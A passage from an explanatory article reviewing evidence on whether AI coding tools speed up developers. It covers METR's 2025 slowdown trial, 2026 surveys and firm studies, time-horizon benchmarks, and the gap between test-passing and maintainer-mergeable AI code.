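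Michels and colleagues appear to have done this. They write that the follow-up left the estimate for the original group "essentially unchanged". Their table gives −19% for the 2025 result, labelled a slowdown, and −18% for the returning developers. They had reversed METR's sign for the first figure, so that minus meant slower, but not for the second. In METR's notation, the estimate went from +19% to −18%, a swing of 37 percentage points. The error makes the best available indication that the slowdown had faded look like confirmation that it persisted.

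### Later evidence about speed and value

Nobody has repeated the 2025 trial with late-2026 tools. Research from 2026 instead measures people's opinions, the pace of a company's research, or the amount of software that developers produce.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

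METR expected this difference. AI makes some tasks so quick that people do ones they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the project hardly needed one, the time saved adds little value.

The survey measures what people believe, and METR had already shown that such beliefs can be very wrong. Respondents estimated that their work in March 2025 was 1.3 times as valuable with AI as it would have been without it. METR's 2025 trial was under way that month and found a slowdown, though it studied different people doing different work. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may favor AI enthusiasts. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the perception gap. METR was able to check the public work of two people who reported gains of at least tenfold,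 and was confident that both had exaggerated.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this figure, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though he stressed that others at METR disagreed. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, an assumption that METR had designed its 2025 trial to avoid.

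METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers an entire company. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

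METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

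The assessment is good evidence that AI has become much more useful to at least one group of researchers. But it can't be used to calculate how much the time an open-source developer takes to fix a bug has changed. Anthropic has models it hasn't released, and Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is harder to see in its public models alone. A company can also speed up its research by having agents run more experiments, even if none of its programmers finish a given task sooner.

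### When more code does not become more software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes in the work at early adopters with changes at firms that adopted later or not at all. This method is less reliable than random assignment because it assumes that the firms would have changed in similar ways without the tools.

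After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished work items, which Chen and Stratton used to measure output, rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. They checked whether the items had become bigger and found no sign of it.

The researchers traced the shortfall to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. The study counts everyone at a firm that adopted the tools, including people who didn't use them, so the gains for active users may be larger.

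Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Successive generations of AI tools, up to autonomous agents, raised commits by a cumulative 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* adds that more apps reached popular app stores without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

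METR's trials would largely miss this kind of bottleneck because they don't count the time a developer's colleagues spend reviewing. A developer could finish every task faster while the team released hardly any more software.

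## How a slowdown fits with rising benchmark results

The 2025 slowdown was hard to reconcile with AI models' strong results on software benchmarks, including METR's. That spring, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour. Developers in the trial used that model, and many of their tasks were about that long. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, even though a tool that can do half of such tasks by itself ought to save people time.

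### What a time horizon measures

METR collects software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that are self-contained and that a program can grade. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it turns them into a time horizon. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. In outline:

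P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log t))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are numbers that METR estimates for each agent. The chance of success falls as t grows, reaching 50% at the time horizon, t = e^(a/b).

The horizon describes how hard a task is, and the agent usually needs much less time than a person when it succeeds. An agent with a two-hour horizon can have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

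The time horizon and the slowdown are compatible because METR measured the first by scoring unaided agents and the second by timing people. In a simple model, a task takes T minutes by hand. With AI, the developer spends h minutes on prompting, waiting and checking, and the result is usable with probability p. If it isn't, the developer does the task by hand. The average time with AI is then h + (1 − p) × T, so AI saves time only if h is less than p × T.

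If an agent succeeds half the time on a one-hour task, and the developer redoes the failures by hand, using it saves time only if prompting, waiting and checking take less than 30 minutes. If they take 40 minutes, the average rises to 70 minutes, a slowdown of 17%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that the disagreement is about how often agents succeed and how much time developers spend using them. METR suspected that the success rate was lower than benchmarks suggested, because code can pass a set of tests and still be unusable.

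### The trial's tasks without a developer

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 describes a test of this idea. METR took 18 issues (requests for a fix or a feature) from the 2025 trial, 15 from stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a testing library for Python. Maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 78 minutes.

An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without human help. METR gave it a copy of the project from before the human fix, then ran the tests the developer had written for that fix. The agent could not see these tests. METR excluded several attempts in which the agent found the human solution on GitHub.

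Under this algorithmic scoring, the agent succeeded 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. That is about the rate expected from its time horizon for tasks a little longer than an hour. METR staff then reviewed one submission for each of 15 issues and found that none could be merged without substantial further work. The table gives the share of submissions with each kind of problem.

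| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting, style or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code, such as wordy or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these problems. In one case, the agent wrote a function for stdlib that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in half. The code worked, but it was longer than the human version, did not use an existing function that did part of the job, and lacked adequate tests or documentation. METR thought a person could fix it in 15 minutes.

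The instructions may have caused some of the failures. For example, METR didn't mention documentation in its prompt. But it did tell the agent to run the project's automatic style checks, and about three quarters of the submissions still had formatting or style errors.

METR warned that both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than most software. It had picked issues with many tests, and such issues may be more clearly defined than usual. The agent was basic, and METR had spent only a few hours improving its instructions, so METR did not treat the results as an upper limit on what AI could do. The sample is also small. If 18% of such submissions were mergeable, a batch of 15 would still contain none about one time in 20.

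### Whether repairs explain the slowdown

Code that isn't mergeable can still be a useful draft. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. As an illustration, the average repair time can be subtracted from the time maintainers took to do the issues themselves:

78 − 42 = 36 minutes

A developer who spent less than 36 minutes on prompting, waiting and review would still have saved time. A 19% slowdown would make the task last about 93 minutes, which requires 51 minutes on these steps in addition to the repairs. The repairs needed to make test-passing code mergeable therefore do not cause a slowdown on their own, but they make the possible saving so small that these steps could cancel it.

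These figures are very rough. METR staff guessed the repair times by comparing each submission with the human solution, and the two averages cover slightly different sets of issues. A developer could also do better than these figures by throwing away a bad draft at once, or worse by spending an hour trying to rescue it.

### Context, reliability and working with a person

METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to the code, such as new hires or freelancers, whereas the trial's developers already knew their repositories well. If a maintainer is four times as fast as a newcomer, a one-hour horizon is equivalent to 15 minutes of the maintainer's time. Most tasks in the trial would then have been well beyond what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reliably do.

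The August experiment is some evidence against this explanation. If familiarity made a fourfold difference, issues that took maintainers 78 minutes would take newcomers about five hours, and an agent with a one-hour horizon should rarely have passed the tests. It passed 38% of the time, but the margin of error is wide enough that a smaller difference remains plausible. METR wrote in a footnote that using maintainers' times should make these issues easier than benchmark tasks of the same length. This seems backwards, because a job that takes an expert on the code an hour should be harder than one that takes a newcomer an hour.

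AI could slow down developers who know the code well even if their familiarity made no difference to the agent's success rate. A maintainer who can do a task in 20 minutes can save at most 20 minutes by using AI, but may spend nearly as long as anyone else waiting for AI code and reading it.

Gary Marcus has long complained that generative AI is unreliable, and that complaint readily applies to a measure that requires success only half the time. If developers can't tell which half of the results is wrong, they have to check all of them. One of the time-horizon research's main authors largely accepts this, warning in a note on METR's website that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over every shorter task. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. Even if an AI system needs help half as often, each remaining failure may be more complicated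 and take longer to fix.

METR's usual reply is that time horizons at 80% success have grown at a similar rate to those at 50%. This is weak support because METR gets both figures from the same simple curve, so they are not independent measurements. METR would need far more tasks to estimate a 99% horizon, around 300 varied ones for each range of task lengths.

A better reply is that an unreliable tool can still save time if its mistakes are quick to find. In the simple model above, an agent that succeeds on only a quarter of one-hour tasks cuts the average time to 55 minutes if prompting, waiting and checking take ten. Marcus's complaint explains why AI saves less time than its benchmark scores suggest, but it explains a slowdown only if checking also takes a long time, as it probably did for the many developers in the trial who read every line the AI wrote.

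Benchmarks also let the agent work alone, so nobody loses time while it runs. In the trial, a developer was usually waiting for it and sometimes steering it. Human help should make a usable result more likely, but it takes time, which is what METR was measuring. Developers were free to ignore the AI, so someone who always knew when it would help should not have been slower on average, but the perception gap suggests that they often didn't know.

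According to the note, estimating a speedup from a time horizon would require data on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand. A time horizon includes none of this data.

### Code that passes tests but that maintainers reject

In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison, this time with maintainers as reviewers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. When METR ran its 2025 trial, the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of these issues, according to automated tests.

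Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. All but a few of the pull requests had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and did not tell the maintainers the source of each change.

The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much these decisions vary. METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. Even then, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Across all attempts, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automated grading. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the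 code or didn't fix the issue.

METR was lenient in telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, one of the most common problems in the August experiment. The changes were also much smaller, with human versions averaging about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in August. The smaller size may be why maintainers found many of the AI versions acceptable.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after feedback. METR therefore did not claim that the models could not write mergeable code, and thought better instructions could fix many of the problems. The study shows that first drafts often needed more work, but not how long that work would take. METR concluded only that the gap perhaps made the 2025 slowdown "slightly less surprising".

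METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but only 8 minutes when it meant approval by maintainers. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 31 and 6 minutes. Most SWE-bench issues take similar amounts of time to fix, so these estimates are unstable, but METR was confident that the difference between the two measures is large.

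It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. But that difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

### Newer models

Time horizons have grown enormously since the 2025 trial.

| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
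|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues dated November 20, 2026. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon of the best models is doubling about every 3.6 months.

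Individual horizon estimates are imprecise, especially the long ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR employee Cotra (2026), gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's January 2026 collection had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. It added longer tasks for the November update.

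The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But multiplying the horizon by the same amount doesn't represent the same gain in ability each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

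METR's update also included work that is hard to grade automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

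The size of the mergeability gap for current models is unknown. The newest model in METR's maintainer study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. If the ratio of 50 to 8 minutes still held, a 40-hour horizon would shrink to a little over six hours, longer than the tasks in the 2025 trial. But there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for different models and much longer tasks.

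The closest recent evidence comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported on agents doing real tasks for its researchers. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. These success rates are much lower than a time horizon of a work week would suggest.

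*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argued from such data that popular projections greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam used horizons extrapolated from an index of many benchmarks, not METR's measurements, so the comparison doesn't measure how far METR's figures are off. It does support the view that AI still does worse on real work than on automatically graded tasks. None of these success rates includes the time people spend prompting and checking, so they don't measure whether current tools make a developer faster.
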